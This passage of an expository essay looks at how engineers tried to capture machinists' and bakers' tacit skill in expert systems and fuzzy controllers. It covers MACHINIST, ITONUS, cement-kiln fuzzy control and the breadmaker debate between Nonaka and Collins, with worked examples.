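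The engineer gave the machinist a drawing and asked him to think aloud while he planned the job. The record of such a session is called a protocol. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report reliably on what they are attending to at the moment. The method should therefore work better for planning, which is slow and deliberate, than for the feel of a handwheel.

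Next came protocol analysis. The engineer searched the record for what the machinist had noticed, what he had concluded from it and what he did next, and often went back to ask him why. *Observing Machinists' Planning Methods* (Hayes, 1987) describes a block that needs a slot and a sloping face. If the machinist cuts the slope first, one jaw of the vice has to press on the slope while he cuts the slot, and the part may ride up out of the vice. Cutting the slot first avoids this. After seeing a few cases like this, an engineer might write: IF a part needs a slot and a sloping face, AND the vice would have to grip the slope during the slotting, THEN cut the slot first.

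The engineer then coded the rule, ran it on new parts and showed the resulting plans to the machinist. Bourne stresses that the machinist judged how the rules behaved, not the rules as written. Suppose the rule lacked its second condition, and on one new part the slope removed only a corner and left plenty of flat side for the jaw. The machinist would object that the order did not matter for that part, the engineer would add the condition, and the cycle would start again.

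All this took so long that people in the field called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum was already using the word in 1977. At Carnegie Mellon, work on MACHINIST, a planning program with about 180 rules, ran from February 1985 to May 1987, which is fewer than 80 rules a year. Digital's R1 grew no faster for each person working on it. Rules could also go out of date. Bourne expected that new clamps or more capable machines would require different ones, and saw that changing a system by hand was as laborious as building it. (Collins, who helped to build a small expert system for crystal growing, met difficulties of his own.)

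The group tried to collect the machinist's knowledge faster with a program that drew a metal block of random size, held in a vice. The machinist judged whether it was safe to cut the top face. If the block was too tall, the machinist lowered it with the mouse until it looked safe and saved the result. Each judgement took about three seconds to collect, down from about five minutes when engineers set up the examples by hand.

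The answers still did not form a rule. A graph of safe height against width showed two different limits. The machinist worried about vibration with a block half an inch (13 mm) wide and four inches high, but with one 5.5 inches wide and eight inches high, he worried that the cut would lever it out of the vice. The switch between the two limits came at a width of about one inch. A person could see this on the graph, but the group knew of no satisfactory statistical method for separating the two curves automatically. One remedy it considered was asking the machinist for his reason each time, which meant relying on conversation again. Later systems that learn from data took up the same problem with better methods.

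### MACHINIST

Several engineers considered using expert systems to plan machine work. Nau (1982), in *Expert Computer Systems, and Their Applicability to Automated Manufacturing*, had already discussed the idea for a research factory at the US National Bureau of Standards. MACHINIST, which Caroline Hayes wrote at Carnegie Mellon, followed what machinists do unusually closely. Over a year and a half, she recorded 26 protocols from two machinists, each with more than 15 years' experience.

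The experts began by scanning the drawing for problems, especially features (the shapes to cut into the block) that would make the part hard to hold later. In one protocol, the machinist grouped the features that he could cut with the same side facing up. He then worked out how each group restricted the others, and eventually drew a diagram because he could not keep all the restrictions in his head. Two of the groups could go first in either order, and the remaining three had to follow in a fixed sequence.

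He also planned how to square the block, which means machining its sides smooth and at right angles so that he could measure everything else from them. The order for squaring depends only on the raw material, so he could work it out on its own and merge it with the other diagram afterwards. If squaring and a slot both need side 4 facing up, one clamping can serve for both.

The program copied this method. *Using Goal Interactions to Guide Planning* (Hayes, 1987) reports that it had about 180 rules, 49 of which identified troublesome interactions and similar problems. Its input was a list of the part's features, which somebody had to prepare from the drawing. Hayes left out the grouping, which only saves time, and the machinist's final check of the plan. She reasoned that the check was unnecessary as long as the parts contained only interactions that the program had rules for. She was right,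 but the program could not tell when a part contained other interactions. Bobrow and colleagues noted the same weakness in expert systems generally, whose rules often do not specify the limits of their knowledge.

To test the program, Hayes had it plan how to make three parts that looked simple but had hidden difficulties. Two second-year apprentices, a third-year apprentice and a journeyman (a qualified machinist) with five years' experience planned the same parts. Two machinists with more than 15 years' experience then ranked the five plans for each part without knowing who or what had made them. The best plan got 5 points and the worst got 1.

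The program averaged 4.0 points, and the four people averaged 3.8, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.6. The program took about 3.5 minutes per part on a Sun workstation, while apprentices took about 20 and experts 10 to 12. The two judges agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means identical rankings).

This was a success, but the lead was narrow. Two judges each ranked three sets of plans, making six rankings, so the difference between 4.0 and 3.8 is one place in one ranking. One judge had supplied a rule that the program used. He said that whoever had made the plan containing it was "a man after my own heart". His praise is good evidence that the program had reproduced his judgement, but weak evidence that the plan was good by anyone else's standards.

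The least experienced apprentices could not foresee the interactions or find the mistake in a finished plan. Hayes thought they lacked a perceptual skill that the experts had. In this narrow field, a few dozen rules could substitute for that skill.

The next test, which used a wider range of people, followed two more years of development (Hayes and Parzen, *An Achievement Test for Knowledge-Based Systems*). The new version did better than machinists with 2, 2, 5, 5, 7, 11 and 24 years' experience and worse than two with 8 and 11 (Hayes and Parzen 1997, *QUEM*). Hayes concluded that it performed like someone with seven or eight years' experience. Years are a rough measure of skill, since the program did better than a machinist with 24 years' experience and worse than one with eight. The later method, QUEM, fits a line relating people's experience to their average ranking and gives the program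 a range of years instead of a single figure.

Hayes and Parzen had first tried to measure the quality of a plan with a formula instead of using judges. Their experts thought that cost, feasibility and reliability mattered, but no version of the formula they tried matched the experts' verdicts, although the experts usually agreed with one another. Reliability was the worst problem, because estimating how likely a plan is to fail takes wide experience of failed plans. Making good plans was therefore easier to formalise than judging them.

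MACHINIST planned only for parts cut from a solid block and held in an ordinary table vice. The aircraft engine maker Pratt & Whitney supplied seven test designs, but six of them started from castings, which are already close to their final shape. Bourne admitted that this might put the basic method in question.

The protocols also revealed a skill that the program lacked. The group asked two machinists to plan parts in titanium, which they had hardly ever cut. One of them, unsure how the thin sections would behave, sketched three ways of holding the part and chose to try the quickest first. "I predict it will vibrate, but I am not sure," he said. He would watch the cut, stop if the vibration was bad and try the next method, and he left extra metal on the part so that a failure would not ruin it. He would also learn something about titanium from the attempt. The group wrote these strategies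 down but left adding them to the program for future work.

MACHINIST seems not to have been used outside the laboratory. Nadel (1997), in *Seats of Knowledge*, describes IMADE, a successor developed at Berkeley. It used similar rules to work out which cuts had to precede others, then planned the work with ordinary algorithms that minimised set-ups and tool changes. IMADE's rules had direct access to a geometric model of the part, whereas MACHINIST had to express shapes in awkward logical statements. Nadel thought that knowledge-based systems had made dramatic progress in the 1990s and knew of some at large companies, but he found very few products on sale for small and medium-sized firms.

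### What machinists watch and listen for

The Carnegie Mellon group also studied machinists during the cutting. Bourne divides making a single part into nine stages, from planning and programming through three kinds of set-up to inspection. Just before cutting, the machinist makes what Bourne calls the phantom pass. He runs the program in the air above the metal and pictures where the tool will be when it is cutting. He considers whether the program has errors, whether the tool could hit a clamp and whether the speeds look right for this part.

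The group then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how intensively the machinist used his eyes and ears for each check during the roughing cuts. Bourne warns that such figures are extremely qualitative.

| What the machinist checks | Sight | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip coming off the tool | 10 | 0 |
| Surface finish | 6 | 2 |
| Tool and clamps in normal running | 9 | 1 |
| Unforeseen accidents | 1 | 9 |
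| Condition of the tool during a cut | 2 | 8 |
| Condition of the tool between cuts | 10 | 0 |

Machinists relied mostly on sight to check for something in particular, and on hearing to notice unexpected problems. Hearing also lets one machinist run several machines at once. Bourne describes machinists who stand chatting and seem idle, but go straight back to a machine when it makes a new sound.

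The group asked what the machinist was trying to find out, rather than simply copying these habits, because another sensor might do the job better than an imitation eye. Sometimes a measurement was enough. For an automatic clamping system, the group had machinists tighten clamps with instrumented torque wrenches and used the readings to program the machine, turning what Collins calls somatic knowledge into a number. Grinding was harder. People change how they press as the metal changes and the disc clogs, so a single force value would not have been enough.

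A machinist needs to know whether a worn tool is still usable, which is different from knowing how much it has worn. Bourne gives a rule that connects the two, slightly reworded here: IF the rounded nose of the tool is intact AND the wear on its flank (the side that rubs against the work) is less than 0.030 inch (about 0.76 mm), THEN "The tool is still usable."

In Bourne's example, a camera photographs the tool's edge, and a vision program extracts two facts from the picture: the nose is intact, and the wear is 0.023 inch (0.58 mm). The engine checks that the nose is intact and that the wear is below 0.030 inch, then concludes in one step that the tool is usable. All the difficulty lies in measuring the wear from a picture of shiny metal. Bourne's main advice is that the people who write the rules should work with the people who build the vision system, because otherwise a rule may require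 a fact that no camera can supply.

According to Bourne's own account, though, the machinist wants to know whether the edge will last through the whole of the next part, because changing a tool in the middle of a cut takes time and usually leaves a mark. The rule does not determine this. The edge has only 0.18 mm of permissible wear left. If it were the edge for which Taylor's equation predicted a life of 51 minutes, and it wore steadily, it would reach the limit in about 12 minutes, enough to finish a ten-minute part but not a twenty-minute one. A better rule would also need the rate of wear and the length of the next cut, which a program could obtain. A trained machinist, by comparison, can judge by eye how far through its life a tool is to within about 20 percent.

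The group tested vision in the laboratory on worn tools, surfaces and a block moving under a cutter. By subtracting each video frame from the next, it could tell that the tool was turning, that cutting had begun and that the tool had not broken. One vision system went beyond these tests and measured turbine blade blanks for a forging cell at the manufacturer Westinghouse. All five case studies in Bourne's chapter on sensing concern vision, although the group had rated hearing much higher than vision for detecting accidents and for following the tool during a cut. Its work on hearing had produced the fewest results.

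### How to hold the part

The group's clamping rules came from machinists and handbooks, and covered the order of the cuts, the choice of clamp and where to put it. They had three levels. Level I rules are necessary. For example, the part must fit in the clamp, and the clamp must stay out of the tool's path. Breaking one usually means scrapping or redoing the part. Level II rules prevent particular problems such as bending or vibration, and Level III rules save time.

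When rules conflicted, their levels determined which one applied. In Bourne's example, a part needs two equal pockets in one face and a hole drilled from the opposite face. The hole breaks into the edge of one pocket. A Level III rule is to cut equal pockets one after the other, to avoid changing tools. A Level II rule is to drill a hole before cutting the feature it opens into, because otherwise the drill may catch on the edge and break. The Level II rule takes priority, so the plan is to mill the pocket that the hole does not touch, change to the drill and make the hole, then change back and mill the other pocket. This order adds one tool change.

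Some rules contained numbers that experts had estimated. For example, a part will probably need a special fixture if the surfaces left for clamping fall below about 10 percent of the original block's outside area. Toe clamps, which press a part down onto the machine's table, take about five times as long to set up as a vice but bend the part less. For thin parts, like the one held with a strip of brass in the last example, the experts estimated how thin a wall could be at each length before it buckled. The designers also planned to check the proposed set-ups by calculating force and vibration.

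The clamping rules were a design for a planner, and Bourne reports no trial of them against machinists. The hardware for moving and holding the parts was still being built. He also thought that the vision and planning components would need something more flexible than a fixed list of commands. In *Manufacturing*, Bourne (1987) proposed a programming language for craft skills that worked as a dialogue between the system's components, because a craft solution has to be tried, modified and tried again.

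The group's Cell Management Language did reach a factory, where it ran the Westinghouse forging cell and let machines from different makers exchange messages. It coordinated the machines but did not contain a smith's or a machinist's skill. In *Automation and craftsmanship*, Bourne and Wright (1988) concluded from this experience that automated systems still lacked the elements of craftsmanship.

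### ITONUS

A group at the University of Louisville in Kentucky chose the more modest task of advising a lathe operator. Ward, Ralston, Karwowski and colleagues (1991), in *ITONUS*, describe a system that ran on an IBM AT, an ordinary office computer of the time. They used EXSYS, a commercial expert system "shell" that supplied the inference engine but no rules. The initial knowledge base, which covered setting up and controlling work on a lathe, came from interviews with a journeyman machinist.

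The system advised on faults in common lathe operations and on some aspects of the set-up, and left people to do the sensing and take action. This avoids the hardest problem the Carnegie Mellon group faced, but limits how much the system can help, since a novice may describe the trouble wrongly and an expert may not need advice. Other researchers designed decision aids specifically for skilled lathe operators.

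Ward and colleagues concluded that it was feasible to elicit and mimic at least a portion of an expert machinist's knowledge. This cautious claim is probably fair, but their summary of the results includes no factory use and no comparison with other machinists, like the one Hayes made. Relying on a single informant is also a weakness, because nobody can tell whether the rules describe the trade or one man's way of working without asking other machinists.

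### Verbal rules that ran a kiln

The clearest early success in turning operators' rules into automatic control came from cement making. A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns slowly while ground limestone and clay move down it towards a flame. At the hot end, at around 1,450 °C, the material fuses into lumps called clinker. Operators adjust the coal, air and kiln speed, guided by one or two gas instruments and by how the hot zone looks. Engineers found the process very hard to model because it responds slowly and several things change at once.

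The operators, however, had rules of thumb such as "if the burning zone is hot and the oxygen is low, cut the coal a little", and an operators' textbook already listed 27 rules for running a kiln. An ordinary program cannot use vague words like "hot" or "a little". Fuzzy control, which builds on the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets (1965), gives such words a numerical meaning by letting a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

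Here is an example with invented numbers. Below 1,450 °C the burning zone is not hot at all, at 1,500 °C it is fully hot, and in between the degree rises in a straight line. At 1,470 °C the zone is hot to degree 0.4 and normal to degree 0.6. Oxygen counts as fully low at 1 percent or less and as not low at 2 percent or more, so at 1.3 percent it is low to degree 0.7. There are two rules:

- IF the zone is hot AND the oxygen is low, THEN cut the coal by 3 percent.
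- IF the zone is normal AND the oxygen is low, THEN cut the coal by 1 percent.

A common way to handle AND is to take the smaller of the two degrees. The rule for a hot zone therefore applies to degree 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 0.7, and the rule for a normal zone applies to degree 0.6. The controller averages the two actions, weighted by these degrees:

(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 1.8 percent

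If the kiln is burning 10 tonnes of coal an hour, the controller cuts this to 9.82. (Many fuzzy controllers average whole shapes instead of single figures, but the principle is the same.)

An ordinary rule would need a boundary between "normal" and "hot", say at 1,475 °C. The cut would then be 1 percent at 1,474 °C and 3 percent at 1,476 °C, and it would jump between the two whenever the kiln hovered near the boundary. With the fuzzy rules, the cut rises only from 1.96 to 2.04 percent over the same two degrees. This is probably closer to what an operator does, and because the change is gradual, an error of a few degrees in choosing where "hot" begins does little harm.

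In the late 1970s Holmblad and Østergaard, two engineers at the Danish cement equipment firm F.L. Smidth, tried fuzzy control on a working kiln. They reported results at least comparable with the operators'. Unlike MACHINIST and ITONUS, the system became one of the firm's commercial products and ran real plants. People still supervised the kiln, took over when something unusual happened and adjusted the definitions of words such as "hot".

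The kiln was a good candidate because its operators had already put many of their rules into words, so the elicitation was largely done. The controller could measure most of what the rules mentioned, or something closely related to it. A kiln also changes slowly, which gives the controller time to make a small correction and see the result before making another. It makes much the same product for years, so the weeks an engineer spends adjusting the rules bring lasting benefits. Even so, the operators may not have put everything into words, and the lime kiln operator who could hear that something was wrong would still have been useful.

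Several engineers also tried fuzzy control on metal cutting. Zhu, Shumsheruddin and Bollinger published a study of it for machine tools in 1982, Sakai and Ohkusa described a fuzzy controller for turning in 1985, and Ralston and Ward, two of ITONUS's developers, wrote about fuzzy control of lathes in 1987. Bourne considered the technique adequate for adjusting a process in sensibly sized steps, but wanted a more uniform method that treated verbal and numerical information equally.

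Fuzzy control is less promising on a lathe. At 955 revolutions per minute the shaft turns about 16 times a second, so a controller has little time to make a small change and wait for the result. Fuzzy rules can still smooth the response to a rising load. An ordinary control with a 2.4 kW limit does nothing at 2.39 kW and acts at 2.41 kW, while a fuzzy one could begin to reduce the feed at 2.0 kW. But the power formula already models load well, and for chatter, which lacks a good model, the rules still need a way to identify the cause.

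Short runs make this worse. In the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering, Brian Ferguson of the machine builder Hardinge said that "intelligent machining" had progressed slowly partly because optimising processes for small lots had not been worth the trouble. Fuzzy rules for a lathe have the same problem, since somebody has to decide what "high" means for each kind of cut. A load of 2.4 kW is high for the shaft's roughing cut, but a finishing cut 0.5 mm deep, at the same speed and a feed of 0.1 mm, has a normal load of 0.25 kW, so "high" would have to start at about 0.3 kW.

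## When can a machine copy an action without the worker's understanding?

The fuzzy controller on the cement kiln adjusted the coal much as an operator would, although nothing in it represented what cement is or what it is used for. A machine can evidently do part of a skilled job without the worker's understanding. Collins has tried to explain which parts, and who supplies the understanding once the worker has gone. He drew on two products of the 1980s, a program for growing crystals that he helped to build and a home breadmaker that two management writers had presented as an example of engineers putting a craftsman's tacit knowledge into a machine.

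### A program for growing crystals

Many electronic devices need single crystals of semiconductor, in which the atoms form one continuous pattern. Researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed new ways of growing these crystals in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and Texas Instruments then scaled up these methods (Lécuyer and Brock, 2006, *The Materiality of Microelectronics*).

In the best-known method, the grower dips a small seed crystal into a pot of molten material and pulls it slowly upwards while turning it. The liquid freezes onto the seed and continues its pattern. Some of this is easy to formalise. If the melt freezes at a steady rate, the crystal's cross-section multiplied by the pulling speed stays constant, so

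d₂ = d₁ √(v₁ / v₂)

where d is the diameter and v the pulling speed, before and after a change. A grower who is pulling a 50 mm crystal at 1 mm per minute and speeds up to 1.2 mm per minute will get a crystal of about 45.6 mm. Other parts of the work depend on the eye. Some crystals grow with faint ridges along the side, and if the ridges vanish, the pattern has probably broken. "IF the ridges disappear, THEN melt the crystal back and start again" is a good rule for somebody who can tell a fading ridge from a reflection.

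At the University of Bath, Collins worked with Green and Draper on a program for teaching people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. They used APES, an expert system shell written in the programming language Prolog. It could ask the user for a fact that a rule needed. The three published a paper on expert systems in 1985, and a large part of Collins's book *Artificial Experts* (1990) is about the project.

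The rules could come only from what crystal growers were able to put into words. Collins made this limit part of his definition of expert systems, which "use what experts can say about their knowledge" (*Artificial Experts*, quoted by Ennals in *Book Reviews*).

A novice can still learn a good deal from such a program, including the order of the steps, the temperatures and speeds, and why a faster pull makes a thinner crystal. The program can also prompt the novice to report whether the ridges have disappeared. But a novice who has never seen the ridges may answer wrongly, and the engine will then apply its rules correctly to a false fact. To learn to see the ridges, the novice needs to stand beside a grower who can point them out at the right moment. Collins found the same need for personal contact in the sapphire measurements. Ennals describes this as the difference between abstracting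 the rules of a craft, for a textbook or a program, and learning to practise it.

Collins recommended expert systems as tools for people who already have the skill, although he drew this conclusion from a program for teaching beginners. He thought the part of knowledge that cannot be explained causes "insoluble problems" only if people expect non-experts to use the system. Ennals remarks that Collins's recommendation would pose problems for companies that develop expert systems commercially, presumably because many of their customers hoped to manage with fewer experts.

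Collins's conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. R1, the program that configured Digital's computers, needed no expert at the keyboard, because nobody had to perceive anything to supply its facts. The conclusion fits best where users must supply the facts by looking, touching or listening. Even in those cases, some people have the general skill but lack a particular piece of knowledge, like an experienced crystal grower starting on a new compound, or the Carnegie Mellon machinists who had hardly ever cut titanium. A system of rules could help them a lot. One program, judged by one of its builders, is not enough to show how many such users there are. Ennals mentions no trial comparing novices who learned from the program with novices who learned from a grower, which would be needed to measure what practice beside an expert adds.

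### The baker's twist

The Japanese electrical company Matsushita released the first home breadmaker in the late 1980s. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi used it as a leading example in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), and Mondaca's *La máquina de hacer pan* (2023) retells their account.

The early prototypes made faulty bread, and the developers could not work out why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, suggested learning from the best-known baker in Osaka, who worked at the Osaka International Hotel. According to Gourlay's *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, the baker could not tell the team what they needed to know, so a team member became his apprentice. She noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it.

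Tanaka described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", which gave them a rough idea of the kneading. After a year of trial and error, the team produced a specification that reproduced the baker's technique, partly with special ribs inside the container. The company described the method in a manual and built it into the product, which set sales records.

Nonaka and Takeuchi used the case to illustrate a general model of how firms create knowledge, with four processes:

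- **Socialisation** passes tacit knowledge from one person to another through shared work, as when Tanaka learned to knead beside the baker.
- **Externalisation** turns tacit knowledge into words or models, often with the help of a metaphor, such as the phrase "twisting stretch".
- **Combination** joins pieces of explicit knowledge, such as a description of the kneading and the engineers' specifications.
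- **Internalisation** turns explicit knowledge back into skill, as people learn by doing.

If this account is right, it is very useful to anyone who wants to automate a craft, because it means that an apprentice learned the baker's tacit skill, the skill was made explicit in a phrase, and a machine now has it.

### Actions that people want to do the same way every time

Collins thought the machine had no such skill. His reasons depend on a distinction between two kinds of action that he had worked out with the philosopher Martin Kusch.

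In a mimeomorphic action, a person aims to behave the same way whenever the situation is the same. Swinging a golf club is the standard example, since a golfer who has found a good swing wants to repeat it exactly. In a polimorphic action, the right behaviour depends on the social context. Collins and Kusch (1999), in *The Shape of Actions*, give the example of writing a love letter, which would lose its point if the sender used the same wording for everyone. "Mimeo-" refers to copying, and "poli-" is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city" (DevelopSense, a software-testing blog).

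The distinction suggests that an action is mimeomorphic if it still succeeds when an outsider copies the visible movements without knowing what they are for. A golf swing can be copied this way, but a perfect copy of a joke that went down well at a party may be a disaster at a funeral. No rule determines when a joke is appropriate, and as Times Higher Education's *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (2000) points out, a joke is sometimes the most appropriate thing at a funeral too.

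An action can be mimeomorphic even if the behaviour varies. The corrections a cyclist makes to stay balanced change with speed, but balancing is still mimeomorphic because physics alone determines which corrections work. Riding in traffic is polimorphic because the rider has to understand other people.

Collins and Kusch argue that machines cannot act at all, because actions involve intentions, but that they can mimic mimeomorphic actions. An automatic gearbox, for example, mimics gear changing, which drivers want to be smooth and regular. Most North American drivers leave gear changes to the car but still decide when to let somebody in from a side road.

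In production work, whether an action is mimeomorphic depends on what people want from it, and they may change their minds once a machine makes the uniform version cheap. A buyer who once valued the slight differences between hand-thrown bowls may be content with identical ones, which makes pottery for that buyer easier to automate. A machine can also sometimes imitate the result of a polimorphic action well enough. Programs that have learned from large amounts of text can now write a passable love letter, although the sender still has to know whether to send it.

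### Bread with and without the machine

In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested Nonaka and Takeuchi's claim by comparing the actions involved in making bread with and without a breadmaker. They concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. It replaces some others with a different process, and the rest of its success comes from what other people do.

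The distinction sorts the main steps of bread-making roughly as follows, though several of the entries are open to argument.

| Step | The baker's action | With a home breadmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what bread to make, and for whom | Polimorphic | The user decides, usually from the recipes in the manual |
| Weighing the ingredients | Mimeomorphic | The user still does it, with a cup or scales |
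| Adjusting the dough to the flour and the weather | Mostly mimeomorphic, but hard to describe | The flour miller, the manual and the user share the work |
| Kneading | Mostly mimeomorphic | The machine mimics part of it |
| Shaping the loaf | Mimeomorphic for a standard loaf, polimorphic for a festive one | The container determines the shape |
| Baking | Mimeomorphic, apart from judging how dark a crust people like | A heater and a timer, with a choice of settings |
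| Deciding whether the loaf is good enough | Polimorphic | The user and the household decide |

A bread machine takes over kneading and shaping in different ways. Its motor and paddle push and stretch the dough somewhat as hands do, but no part of it shapes the loaf as a baker would. The dough takes its shape by rising until it fills the container. Anyone who wants a plait has to take the dough out and make one by hand.

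In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro describe the breadmaker as a "social prosthesis" that fits into "a rearranged world". It works like a medical prosthesis such as an artificial heart, which does much less than a real heart but can keep a patient alive because the rest of the body makes up for many of the differences.

They also borrowed the term "micro-world" from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had used it for the simplified settings in which researchers tested early artificial intelligence programs. Baking by hand takes place in the ordinary world of customers, seasons and local tastes, while the machine works in a micro-world where designers have fixed nearly everything that could vary. Mondaca considers this a rather loose use of the original term, but it describes the design well. The machine kneads one batch of roughly the right size in one container, so it does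 not have to locate the dough.

### What the user puts right

Collins uses "repair" for the work people do, often without noticing, to correct or complete what a machine does. Someone who is 67 inches tall and needs the figure in centimetres multiplies by 2.54 on a calculator, reads 170.18 and writes 170 on the form. The person makes this repair because they know that nobody states a height to a tenth of a millimetre.

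People start making up for what a breadmaker lacks long before the user switches it on. A recipe might call for 400 g of flour and 260 g of water, which is 65 percent of the flour's weight. This works because millers test and blend their flour so that one bag behaves much like the next. If the user buys a flour that needs only 60 percent, or 240 g, the extra 20 g of water makes the dough sticky. A baker would feel this and add a little flour, but a simple breadmaker keeps kneading for the programmed number of minutes. Its manual may tell the user to lift the lid and add a spoonful of flour if the dough clings to the sides, but then the user has to judge the dough.

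Temperature gives the manual's writer an easier task. Yeast works faster in warm dough, so bakers adjust the temperature of the water to suit the day. They have a rule for this:

water temperature = 3 × desired dough temperature − flour temperature − room temperature − an allowance for the heat of kneading

For dough at 26 °C, with the flour and the room at 20 °C and an allowance of 12 degrees, the water should be at 78 − 20 − 20 − 12 = 26 °C. On a hot day, when the flour and the room are both at 28 °C, it should be 10 °C. Few home users will do this calculation, but the manual can tell them to use chilled water in hot weather. The formula expresses part of the baker's craft, and the manual simplifies the formula into an instruction that a beginner can follow.

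Families make the final repair at the table. Many breadmaker loaves have a hole in the base where the paddle was, and a tall, boxy shape that would look odd in a baker's window. Families cut round the hole, toast the loaf if it has sunk in the middle, and accept the result because they compare it with sliced supermarket bread rather than with the hotel's.

The help people give a machine is so ordinary that they may give the machine credit for it. In *Artificial Experts* Collins warned against using intelligent machines with "too much uncritical charity". His warning matters most to someone who plans to move a machine to a new setting, where the flour is different or the users have never baked, because the people who made up for the machine's limitations will not be there.

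Repair can also be a sensible part of a design. Matsushita did not need a breadmaker that could judge flour, because its customers could buy a standard bag and read a page of instructions. Relying on customers to do this was cheaper than building that skill into the machine.

### Did the engineers capture the baker's skill?

Collins and Ribeiro argued that the breadmaker shows how a machine can work without incorporating human skills, and that its success has nothing to do with making tacit knowledge explicit. Other critics of Nonaka reached similar conclusions with different arguments.

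Gourlay first asked what problem the twist had solved. Nonaka and Takeuchi sometimes wrote that the difficulty was getting the machine to knead properly and sometimes that it was the taste of the bread. Relying on a 1940s handbook of baking, Gourlay replied that taste depends on the ingredients, on how the dough matures and on the baking, but not on the kneading. If taste was the problem, some other change during the long development may have solved it, and the team may have given the credit to the wrong cause, as people often do. (Kneading does affect texture, which many people would include in calling a loaf tasty, so this objection may be weaker than it looks.)

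Engineers could settle whether twisting the dough matters by building two breadmakers that differ only in the twist, baking with the same flour in both, and asking people to judge the loaves without knowing which machine made them. A year of trial and error in which many things changed at once is much weaker evidence.

Gourlay's other objection would stand even if the twist turned out to matter. He thought it was enough to say that Tanaka learned by doing and the engineers then designed a new task. Bread-making is a mixture of mimeomorphic and polimorphic work, and British bakers were already kneading large batches by machine in the 1940s. The designers wanted a product that would sell, and they solved an engineering problem involving a small container, a motor and a heater. Gourlay compared this to human flight, which people achieved by transforming the problem instead of mimicking birds.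 He also doubted that the metaphor had contributed much. In Collins's study of physicists measuring sapphire, exploration and experiment seemed to matter more than figures of speech, and the breadmaker team must have experimented a lot too.

Tsoukas argued that tacit knowledge shows itself only in what people do, and that nobody had converted it into explicit knowledge. He used Polanyi's example of a map. However detailed the map is, the traveller has to find their own position on it, choose a route and match the lines to the streets. Readers also have to interpret the phrase "twisting stretch", and someone who has never handled dough might wring the dough like a wet towel.

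*Articulating Tacit Knowledge*, a later version of the argument, calls the question of what the phrase did accomplish "nagging". In Tsoukas's view, talking about a skill can direct people's attention to features they had overlooked. After Tanaka named the twist, the engineers knew what to look for in the dough and could tell whether a new design came closer to reproducing it. Similarly, when a good foreman tells an apprentice to listen to the end of the cut, the words help because the apprentice is standing at the lathe.

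Mondaca objects that a novice, a master and a machine can all follow the same recipe and still get different results. She attributes the master's advantage to familiarity with the surroundings, which lets him see what the dough needs. Her explanation is plausible for a baker, but the bread machine avoids much of the problem because its surroundings hardly change.

Nonaka's account still has a good deal of support. The team built a working breadmaker, and millions of people with no training have eaten its bread. Gourlay concedes that the breadmaker is the only reasonably good evidence in Nonaka's work that a practical skill was passed on and converted into explicit knowledge. If the account is accurate, it also supports using apprenticeship, which revealed something that questioning the baker had not.

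Collins's own definitions also partly support Nonaka, since they count building a machine that does a task as making knowledge explicit. By that standard, the engineers made explicit a small part of the baker's somatic knowledge, the part held in his hands. They did not capture the rest of his craft, and "the baker's tacit knowledge" is a misleading name for one movement. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much the word "knowledge" should cover.

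Success in business is weaker evidence for the model itself. Nonaka, von Krogh and Voelpel (2006) list companies, including Toyota, Siemens and Matsushita, that report having built projects on the theory. This shows that managers found the theory useful, but sending engineers to work beside craftsmen could be useful whether or not it converts any knowledge.

### Three actions at one lathe

The same division applies to the steel shaft from the first example, which a lathe turns down to 46 mm. Suppose the drawing allows any diameter from 45.95 to 46.05 mm.

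Repeating the tool path is mimeomorphic, because the tool should travel the same 100 mm at the same depth on every shaft, and any variation is a fault. A coded program does this better than a person, and record-playback could do it by replaying a machinist's stored movements. But the same movement does not always produce the same shaft. If the tip of the tool wears back by 0.03 mm, the tool leaves 0.03 mm of extra metal all round, and the diameter grows by 0.06 mm, to 46.06 mm. An operator usually notices the trend and corrects the setting before the shafts go out of limits, which is repair in Collins's sense.

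Judging a worn tool combines the two kinds of action. Measuring the wear is mimeomorphic, since the same edge should give the same answer whoever measures it. A machine can monitor the power of the cut instead of looking at the edge, just as a breadmaker uses a container instead of shaping the loaf by hand. Deciding whether to use the edge for one more part also depends on the circumstances. Suppose that a worn edge has a 2 percent chance of breaking and ruining the next part, and that a new edge costs £8. For a shaft worth £5, the expected loss is 10p, so it makes sense to keep the worn edge. For a casting worth £5,000, the expected loss is £100, so it makes sense to change it. An engineer can program this calculation if somebody keeps the values up to date. But the machinist may also know things that the program doesn't include, such as that the casting is the last one in the building and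 the customer's lorry is due at four o'clock.

Judging whether a part is good enough looks like the easiest of the three to automate, because a gauge can reject every shaft above 46.05 mm, and for many jobs this is enough. But the limit on the drawing only approximates what the part has to do. A shaft of 46.06 mm may be usable if a loose spacer slides over it, or useless if it has to fit a bearing. Deciding whether to accept it is polimorphic work, because somebody may have to telephone the customer, and know whom to ask and how the customer reacted last time.

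Ribeiro (2013), in *Tacit knowledge management*, proposed that the ability to make certain kinds of judgement properly and quickly is central to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. He studied people who make such judgements over two years of research connected with a large industrial plant in Brazil. He also proposed a way to estimate, before a plant opens, how much tacit knowledge its workers will bring, based on how similar their earlier experience is to the new work. This suggests that a company can plan for tacit knowledge without writing it down, through hiring and by arranging who works beside whom.

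A shop can also rearrange the work so that nobody has to make the judgement, as the breadmaker's designers did. If six shafts in a batch of 200 come out at 46.06 mm, throwing them away costs £30, which may be less than the cost of finding out whether the customer could use them. If the part is a single casting worth £5,000, somebody should judge whether it can be used.

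## What goes wrong when fixed rules control a real manufacturing process?

A shop can afford to scrap a few oversize shafts, but a lathe that cuts undersize shafts all night may ruin a whole batch before anyone finds out in the morning. The risk depends largely on how well the people who wrote the rules understood the process.

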